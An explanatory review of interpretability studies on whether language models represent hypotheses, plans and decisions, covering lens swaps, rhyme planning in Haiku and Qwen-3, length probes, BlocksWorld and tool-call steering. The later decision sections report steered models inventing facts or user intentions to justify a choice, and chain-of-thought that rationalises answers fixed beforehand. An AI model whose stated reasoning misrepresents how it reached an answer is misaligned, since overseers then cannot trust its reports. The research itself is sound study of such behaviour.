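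Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate concept, they found a direction without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the direction's variation, yet swapping it redirected 61% of answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space strengths at their original values, swapping the remainder redirected only 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

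A model can use the same intermediate in several operations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the standard swap succeeded 76 times and a swap of twice the strength 101 times. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the lens's directions for numbers don't match the ones the model uses to calculate.

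A concept can also be present in the J-space when the model doesn't rely on it there for the task at hand. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and was asked about a famous author in the passage's language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information needed to write Spanish must also exist outside the swapped directions.

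Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy nearly to zero on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate result, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The effect was selective but still covered a broad group of abilities, since translation, summarising and sonnet writing also got worse. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

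These are some of the strongest interventions on intermediate concepts in a large model. Outsiders can't repeat them on Claude because its weights aren't public, although *J-Space*, an independent explainer, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. But "spider" is a settled step in answering the question, not a tentative hypothesis. Each intermediate concept has its own direction, so the experiments isolate particular concepts, not a feature that marks a concept as a hypothesis.

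### Holding several candidates at once

A model that considers hypotheses should be able to keep more than one answer available. Sonnet 4.5 seems to do this when it silently counts the characters in a line of text. For a 40-character line, the lens shows "forty" in the middle layers, but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", all of which look like competing answers.

Researchers sometimes call such parallel alternatives a "superposition" of answers or tasks. This is different from superposition of features, in which features share dimensions. Suppose "measles" has the direction (1, 0) and "rubella" has the direction (0, 1). The activation (0.7, 0.3) contains both candidates, but their directions are orthogonal, so the features are not in superposition. But three features represented in two dimensions are in superposition even when only one of them is active and the activation contains no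 alternatives.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how many concepts the J-space can hold. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read were visible at any comma across all the relevant layers combined, but only one or two in any single layer. With related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared early on, including ones the model had not reached yet. The model was probably representing the category "animal", which makes many animal words more likely, rather than 80 separate words.

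The model could hold two unrelated concepts at the same token when instructed to, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept. How many things the model can hold at once may therefore depend on how much work each one requires.

Uncertainty about what a word refers to seems to disappear early. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", researchers replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. A model could still represent uncertainty about a diagnosis differently, because that uncertainty comes from evidence rather than an artificial blend of two words.

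### From a candidate to a degree of belief

A high lens score means that an activation tends to make the model produce a word, which doesn't necessarily reflect how probable the answer is according to the model. A diagnosis might score highly because the model is about to rule it out. The lens also treats an activation as an unordered collection of words. If it showed "measles", "rubella" and "unlikely", the list would not show which disease was unlikely. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, while many hypotheses, such as "frost cracked the pipe overnight", take a whole sentence to express.

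A test for degrees of belief could compare a candidate's strength with the evidence. Suppose a model starts with a 60% belief in measles and 40% in rubella, and a blood test comes back positive in 90% of measles cases and 30% of rubella cases. After a positive result, the belief in measles should rise to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%

A feature for this belief should rise after a positive result and fall after a negative one, whether or not the text contains "perhaps" or "probably". Artificially raising the feature should make the model accept measles on weaker evidence, not just mention it more often.

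Gurnee and colleagues did not run such a test, and neither their work nor the SAE studies of hypothesis words isolates a general "hypothesis" feature. A general feature would have to be active for tentative answers on any subject and become inactive once the evidence settled the question. It would also have to be necessary for the model to revise answers, but not to recall them.

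## Planning features

A plan is easier to test for than a degree of belief, because the model's later words show whether it carried out the plan. Rhyming couplets are a convenient case. The second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "rabbit"

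Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

Researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had made it likely. An important group was active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line. Features for the closing sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These then activated features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

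Next they changed the features at the line break and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a "green" feature from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme. The same kind of change at other tokens didn't affect the last word.

The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to choose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," for example, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare",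 so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word, and the 70% figure may be slightly too high.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They present their cases to show that a mechanism exists, not to estimate how common it is. They also say that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

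### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that a model doesn't write out. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. The paper separates the two because a representation can cause a later word without affecting anything the model writes before it. Emmanuel Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.

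In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. If so, this is forward planning, but the representation probably doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin", since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The definition also rules out cases where later words are merely predictable. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

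### Tracing "an" back to "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before "accountant". A model that hasn't planned a particular word would do better to write "a", which is much more common. They tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which require "an".

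To find out how a model chose the article, they built a circuit of transcoder features for each prompt. They replaced every MLP block with a transcoder of 163,840 features and added back the transcoders' errors, so the combined model exactly matched the original on that prompt. They also held constant the attention patterns, which control how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and the scaling factors that the model applies between blocks.

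With all this fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product. If the first feature has strength z and writes in direction d, and the second reads from direction e, the first adds

z × (d · e)

to the second, apart from a fixed scaling. When the effect passes through an attention block, a fixed matrix transforms d first. The circuit is the network of the largest effects, from the words of the prompt to the scores for the next token. It leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing where the model attends.

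In the 14B model's circuit for this prompt, features for accounting activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters. These activate features that promote "an".

The table shows results for this task and three similar ones. In each task, an earlier word has to agree with a later one. Recall is how often the model produces a given form when that form is needed.

| Task | Example | Performance on the harder form | Changing the planned-word features |
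|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "an accountant" | The 0.6B and 1.7B models always write "a"; recall of "an" is above 0.8 only at 14B | Affects "an" cases, hardly affects "a" cases |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1" | Mostly fails below 8B, perfect from 8B upwards | Affects "is" cases only |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | "el pulpo" (the octopus) | Recall of "la" never exceeds 0.6 | Little effect |
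| Chinese measure words | the word that goes between "four" and "horses" | Not a test of ability, because Hanna and Ameisen chose sentences for which larger models give the expected word, and not all have a single correct answer | Swapping in another noun's features brings in its measure word in 20% of cases in small models and 52% in large ones |

Small models fail the "is" or "are" task because they lack the step that uses the result of the subtraction to choose the verb. They can do the subtraction, but they write sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

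### What the interventions on "accountant" show

Hanna and Ameisen set the planned-word features to zero in cases that a model had answered correctly. Performance fell on "an" cases and hardly changed on "a" cases, as expected if "a" is the default that the model writes without those features. In cases that a model had answered incorrectly, they multiplied the features by five, and performance on "an" improved greatly.

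The improvement from boosting is stronger evidence than the loss from ablation, because ablating random active features also did harm occasionally, while boosting random features did not help. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to share much of the 14B model's mechanism but often activate it too weakly. In cases that required "an", these smaller models had far fewer planned-word features active when they were wrong than when they were right.

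A simpler mechanism could produce the same results. The "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned-word features and froze all other features at their original values, which blocks any effect that passes through a later feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "accountant" feature adds 0.1 to the score of "an" directly and another 1.0 by activating a second feature that promotes "an". Multiplying the "accountant" feature's strength by five would raise the score by 4.4, but only by 0.4 if the second feature is frozen. If the whole effect were direct, freezing the second feature would make no difference, so comparing the two increases shows how much of the effect is indirect.

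In the real models, freezing made the effects much weaker. Ablation did less harm, and boosting hurt performance as often as it helped. The features that promote "an" therefore seem to be a real intermediate step.

Steering in a different setting also counts against a direct effect of planned-word features on the article. When Hanna and Ameisen added these features to the openings of children's stories, the models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. An active "accountant" feature probably leads to "an" only when the prompt also makes an article likely.

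Alternatively, the models may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word, so that writing "an" is just the start of writing that unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models use a similar mechanism. Still, in both tasks the later word is only one or two words ahead, far less than a line of verse.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

In a test of longer-range planning, the Qwen-3 models completed couplets from 985 first lines. The 14B model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It mostly seemed to improvise, as the Haiku researchers had expected to find in Haiku. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect that the line is about to end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve features for the sound it has to match. When these end-of-line features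 were suppressed on couplets that the models had previously rhymed, rhyming fell below 20% in all but the smallest model, while the text stayed fluent.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound features at the end of a couplet's first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added the sound features from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time.

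This is forward planning by the definition above, but it may show little more than memory. The features at the end of the first line might simply record the sound that line ended on. If so, changing them would change the rhyme even if the model used the record only when choosing the last word. Backward planning is the better test because a record used only at the end can't affect the words leading up to the rhyme.

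To test whether the model plans a line around its rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the steered model finish each. If the model had fitted the steered line to the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after the steered line than after the original. But it was about equally likely to produce it after either. In the larger models, steering changed the words in the middle of the line more than random sampling would, but those changes did little to prepare for the rhyme.

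Hints of planning did appear over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the 14B model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to the children's stories sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent.

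Haiku may be better at planning than these models, but differences between the experiments could also matter. Lindsey and colleagues changed features for whole words, whereas Qwen's rhyme features represent a vowel or a final consonant, which gives much less information about how a line should lead up to its ending. The rule that selected Qwen's rhyme features also missed some of them.

### Planned words without a general planner

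The features in both studies represent the content of a plan. Haiku's "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, and Qwen's "accountant" feature isn't specific to planning either. Even on the Spanish task, where the noun's gender determines the choice between "el" and "la", the features that Hanna and Ameisen found respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Such a feature is part of a plan because of when it is active and how it affects later features.

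This is good evidence that researchers can isolate a particular planned word, but not that they have isolated planning itself. In the rabbit couplet, the model had two candidate endings available at the line break, which looks like the beginning of a comparison. But nobody has isolated a component that compares candidates whatever the words or task.

Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that there may be no such component, at least in models of this size. In the successful circuits, a feature for the planned word activates later features that determine the preparation. But these later features differ between articles, verbs and measure words, and the couplet circuit works differently again. The researchers conclude that the models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common in the training text, rather than learning a single mechanism.

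They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the earlier mistake doesn't make the later prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own output, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Frontier systems in 2026 are much larger than Qwen-3 14B and have had extensive reinforcement learning, so they could contain a general planner that these experiments would not reveal.

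### Predicting a response before it begins

Some claims about planning rest on probes alone. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small non-linear probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
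- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining itself
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would be right

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance and still worked, though less accurately, on other datasets for the same task. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

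However, much of what the probes detect could come from the prompt itself, and the model may not use that information. A hard question makes a wrong answer more likely, so a probe that detects difficulty could predict correctness even if the model has no plan. Similarly, a story about a pond makes a frog likely, so a probe could predict the frog from the setting. The multiple-choice probe predicts which option a model will pick, so it is evidence about decisions more than planning, as is an early sign that the model will call a tool.

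Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. Their probes did well on Llama 3 8B, the only model that Dong and colleagues had also tested, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers for a choice among four animals. They then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If a model had stored its choice of animal there, it should have switched to the second animal. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

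This makes it unlikely that the information the probes decode at that token determines the animal. However, the intervention left every earlier token unchanged, so the model could have recovered the same choice from the rest of the story if it had stored the plan at several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might be involved, and Llama 3 responded to the intervention more than the other models did. They also argue that the stories do little to prepare for the animal. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" are not evidence of backward planning.

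Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle, and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, then a phase of writing word by word, then a clearer plan as the text accumulates. But they reused probes from the earlier experiments, so accuracy may have fallen because the model represents the same property differently in the middle of a response, rather than because the plan was less clear there.

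### Planning how long to reason

Reasoning models tend to write longer chains of thought for harder problems. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models set this length in advance. Linear probes predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it. On competition mathematics problems, the predictions had correlations above 0.8 with the actual counts, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

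Sheng and colleagues then looked for a direction that controls the length. The problems came in five levels of difficulty, so they took the average activation for each of levels 2 to 5 and subtracted the average for level 1. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder levels. They averaged the four into one vector and steered by adding between −0.2 and 0.2 times that vector to the activations.

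Subtracting the direction shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding it lengthened the reasoning, left the final answer about the same length, and raised accuracy slightly. The largest gain was in a 14B model on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.1%, a difference of fewer than two of the 30 problems.

The direction seems to work largely by changing the score of the marker that closes the reasoning. Adding the direction makes that marker less likely, so the model keeps reasoning. The direction affected this marker much more than it affected random tokens.

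Unlike probing, these experiments show that the direction affects behaviour. But Sheng and colleagues built the direction by contrasting easy problems with hard ones, so it may represent difficulty rather than planned length. A model could represent a problem as hard, become less likely to stop, and write a long chain of thought without planning its length. Lowering the score of the closing marker would lengthen the reasoning even of a model with no plan.

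Long but easy problems could show whether the direction represents planned length or difficulty. Adding up 60 small numbers takes many easy steps, while a hard puzzle may have a short solution once the model finds the idea. The direction should be strong for the sum if it represents planned length, and for the puzzle if it represents difficulty. An expected length would still be a much simpler kind of plan than a sequence of steps towards a goal. Most of the models in these experiments also belong to the Qwen family.

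### When the meaning of an action changes during reasoning

BlocksWorld, a standard test for planning programs, requires a sequence of steps. The solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks using four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but gives everything misleading names. For example, "pick up" may become "attack", and a block that sits on another may be said to "crave" it.

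Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025. It solved 96% of 300 BlocksWorld puzzles with ordinary names and 35% of the same puzzles with one set of misleading names. Across all 15 sets, accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. The model did worst when the new names were related to each other in some other way, such as "plant" and "harvest". The researchers excluded a set of random strings from their analysis because the model recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the names back.

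They tracked how the model represented each action as it reasoned. At regular intervals, they averaged the activations at every mention of the action's name in the last 100 tokens, then subtracted the average over all four actions. This leaves what distinguishes an action such as "attack" from the other three. They then compared actions that had different names but played the same role.

As the reasoning continued, the representations of such actions became more alike, whatever the actions were called. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them. Successful solutions usually took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

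The base model adapted similarly when it read QwQ's text. The change therefore seems to come from reading a long context in which a word has a new use. Reasoning training may mainly help by making the model write that context itself.

To test whether the adapted representations matter, Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted them early in the reasoning, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. They blended each activation on the name of an action or a relation (such as "on top of") with the adapted version, in a ratio of two to one, and rescaled the result to the original activation's length. From layer 20 onwards, this raised accuracy more than random vectors did. Representations averaged over all the sets of names worked best. The gain was about 10 percentage points for some sets but smaller on average.

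In earlier layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meaning. Two further tests gave modest evidence that the adaptation helps. Replacing the activations with the averaged representation of the correct action worked better than using that of a different action, but the model kept reasonable accuracy even when the same vector was used for every action. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The model can evidently get much of the information from elsewhere, perhaps by attending again to the rules in the prompt.

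These results raise a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test. An SAE's dictionary stays the same throughout a text, while the meaning of "attack" changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction stands for violence and another, at right angles to it, for lifting a block. Early on, the activation on "attack" might be 0.9 along the first and 0.1 along the second. After 7,000 tokens, it might be 0.4 and 0.9. A dictionary with an entry for each direction could describe both stages, but someone who had named the entries from short texts would not expect the lifting entry to be active on "attack". A dictionary without the second entry would leave most of the later meaning in the reconstruction error.

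An entry for the ordinary meaning of "pick up" may not be enough either. In ordinary BlocksWorld, where the actions have accurate names, the activations on those names at first had almost no similarity to the adapted representations and became more similar only as the model reasoned. So the adapted representation seems to encode an action's role in this puzzle, which ordinary text may rarely express. A dictionary trained on long solutions might learn an entry for that role, since the representations converge.

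How researchers choose candidate features also matters. Ma and colleagues, for example, cut every text to at most 64 tokens, which is far too short for this kind of change to appear. A direct test would apply one SAE to "attack" after 500 tokens and after 7,000, then compare the active entries and the reconstruction error. If the active entries changed and the error stayed the same, the dictionary would still be usable. However, researchers would have to find out how the model represents a word's meaning at each stage before looking for the features of its plan.

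## Decision features

A decision is easier to label than a plan because researchers can often list the options beforehand and record which one the model takes. For example, a model with access to tools either calls one or responds without one. Reasoning models normally write a chain of thought first, and may seem to choose while writing it. If researchers could read the choice from the activations before the first word of reasoning, and change it by changing those activations, they would have evidence of a feature for the decision.

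### Tool calls before the first word of reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such evidence in two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two collections of requests, and each request came with a list of available tools. In the first collection, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no listed tool can help. The second, taken from the tool-use benchmark BFCL, mixes simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that fit none of them.

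The researchers labelled each request by whether each model called a tool in response. They trained linear probes to predict this label from activations at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random request that led to a tool call above a random one that didn't.

Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-collection pairs. The scores dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

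### A decision or a property of the request?

A probe could get these scores by detecting whether the list includes a suitable tool, since the BFCL requests differ in exactly this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 requests have a suitable tool and 500 don't, and that a model calls a tool for 95% of the first group and 5% of the second. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is present would score 0.95 without detecting anything about the model's choice.

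Other studies show how much can be predicted from the request alone. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations can be used to identify which tool a request calls for. A separate sentence encoder given only the request identified the tool about as well as the activations did. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the length of a programming prompt predicted better than chance whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The activations still predicted success after the researchers controlled for length, but without this control, length could have explained the result.

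A model's activations can also indicate that it needs a tool when it doesn't call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes detected this need in six models with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before acting, its tool-calling score fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, but a probe for the need still scored above 0.9. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore trained separate probes for the need and the action. The action probe's predictions correlated at 0.4 or higher with what the model did, across wide ranges of layers and token positions in nearly every model.

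A better test of a decision would use only requests that a listed tool fits, and check whether the probe distinguishes requests where the model calls the tool from requests where it fails to. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't separate these cases in their main results, so their high scores could come from information about the request, the decision or both.

### Flipping the choice

Steering can provide evidence that probing can't. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations just before the reasoning, separately for requests that led to a tool call (μ₊) and requests that didn't (μ₋). They then steered with the difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋, multiplied by the strengths in the table, adding it to induce tool calls and subtracting it to prevent them. The table shows how often this changed the model's choice across 100 new requests for each combination of model, collection and direction.

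| Model and collection | Strengths | Tool call removed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79% for the flip rates, which leaves out the 3% and 6% at the lowest strength. Adding v once moves the average "no tool" activation to the average "tool" activation, but the lowest strength in the experiment was 4v and the highest was 30v. The high flip rates therefore come from activations far outside the normal range along this direction.

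As a control, the researchers steered with a direction that separates true from false in a set of logic puzzles, where activations have a similar size. This steering changed no choices in either model. That is good evidence that the effect is specific to the tool direction, although a set of random directions would have been a stronger control than one unrelated direction.

The experiment is less informative about when the model decides. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so they were still adding it when the model chose whether to call a tool. Adding it only at the last token of the prompt, then letting the model reason normally, would test whether the early activation determines the choice.

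### Reasoning that supports the new choice

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward tool use at strength 12, it suggested that the user might have meant the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Steering away from tools had the opposite effect on a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The model had a suitable search tool, but it treated the missing state name as a problem and asked for more information.

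Two language models served as judges, comparing each steered response with the original. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision to a tool call. They classified 53 of these responses as inventing facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and the other five as noticing an obstacle and dismissing it. Average reasoning length in the flipped cases rose from 420 to 735 tokens. The judges were told which response was steered and in which direction, which may have affected their verdicts.

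Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises a choice that steering has already determined. However, steering could also change the reasoning first, which could then lead to the tool call. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model. If that model also called the tool, the text alone would be enough to explain the choice.

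### Answers before the chain of thought

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar experiments on answers to yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about a man using his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima was anachronistic. The experiments used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length.

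Each probe was built from the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, taken at the last token before the chain of thought. The letters assigned to the options varied, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for A or B. The last column of the table gives the average change in accuracy across the five models when they reasoned before answering.

| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
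|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues infer that models work out the answers to deduction problems during the chain of thought, so a probe can't read the answers beforehand. This explanation roughly fits the differences between tasks, but not the differences between models on deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24.2 points, yet its answers were also the easiest to read before the chain of thought. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to read at that stage.

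An answer that can be read early isn't necessarily final. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The early activation may therefore hold a preference that later text can override, which is weaker than Cox and colleagues' term "pre-committed answer" suggests.

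Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along perpendicular random directions of the same length, in every combination of model and task. One steered response included the false claim that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported the new answer. The researchers argue that such coherent inventions show the model's reasoning still works. But in a sample of 200 steered responses, a language model judged that only 47 had just a false premise, while 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 40 had just a faulty conclusion. Steering seems to have often damaged the reasoning as well as changing the answer.

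As in the tool-call experiments, the push continued while the model wrote its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the push might work partly by making one answer token more likely. They suggest stopping it before the final answer to separate this effect from a change in the reasoning.

They also converted the directions into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. For anachronisms, the top words included "impossible" as well as answer labels. They conclude that the direction probably represents a task-relevant concept that happens to settle the answer. In the iPhone example, the model could represent the situation as impossible and answer accordingly, without a separate feature for having chosen "yes".

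These results did not carry over well to GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its early answers were much harder to decode on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC was above 0.9. Steering changed a negligible number of answers compared with the random baseline, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model's answers depend more on its chain of thought.

### When reasoning models settle on an answer

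One way to test that suggestion is to interrupt a model after each sentence of its reasoning and make it answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Suppose a model's confidence in its forced answer is 0.20 before any reasoning, then 0.22, 0.25, 0.86 and 0.88 after each of four sentences. They call the third sentence, where confidence jumps the most, the commitment boundary.

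In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer suddenly. Gemma 4 settled after 13–23% of its reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%, depending on the task. Before settling, the models sometimes had high confidence in a different answer.

Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems, either before the boundary, removing the later text, or after it, leaving the earlier text intact.

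| Numbers changed | Answer kept when the changes came before the boundary | Answer kept when the changes came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They describe the later reasoning as "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That term is too strong for the 50% condition, in which corrupting the later text changed 28% of the answers. The comparison also somewhat favours their conclusion, because the model could still read the original calculation when the earlier text was intact, but could not correct mistakes introduced before the boundary when the later text was removed.

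In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used attention probes, which learn how to weight and combine the activations from earlier tokens. They compared these probes with a language model that read the reasoning and reported whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that often require only recall, the probes could predict the model's final answer long before it was clear from the text. In one example, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes' accuracy rose more gradually, and for R1 it rose about as fast as that of the language model reading the text.

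Boppana and colleagues also found that the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses. These responses had less than half as many backtracks, sudden realisations and other reconsiderations per step as the rest. Reconsiderations are therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but they didn't reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction. Which came first varied between the models and question sets.

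These experiments show that answers can be available early, but not that the model has decided by then. A person asked to guess halfway through a calculation might guess correctly and still intend to finish it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that demanding an answer may make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. Neither group tested whether changing the activations its probes used would change the answer.

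### Why GPT-OSS 20B may have resisted steering

GPT-OSS 20B commits to its answers late, which fits Cox and colleagues' explanation that those answers depend on the chain of thought. But Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model could answer without reasoning, so their sample was bound to favour later commitment.

Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because steering changed the tool choices of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. In Qwen3-4B, steering worked better with reasoning switched on. At strength 12 on When2Call, it induced tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, perhaps because a constant push has more chances to take effect in a longer response.

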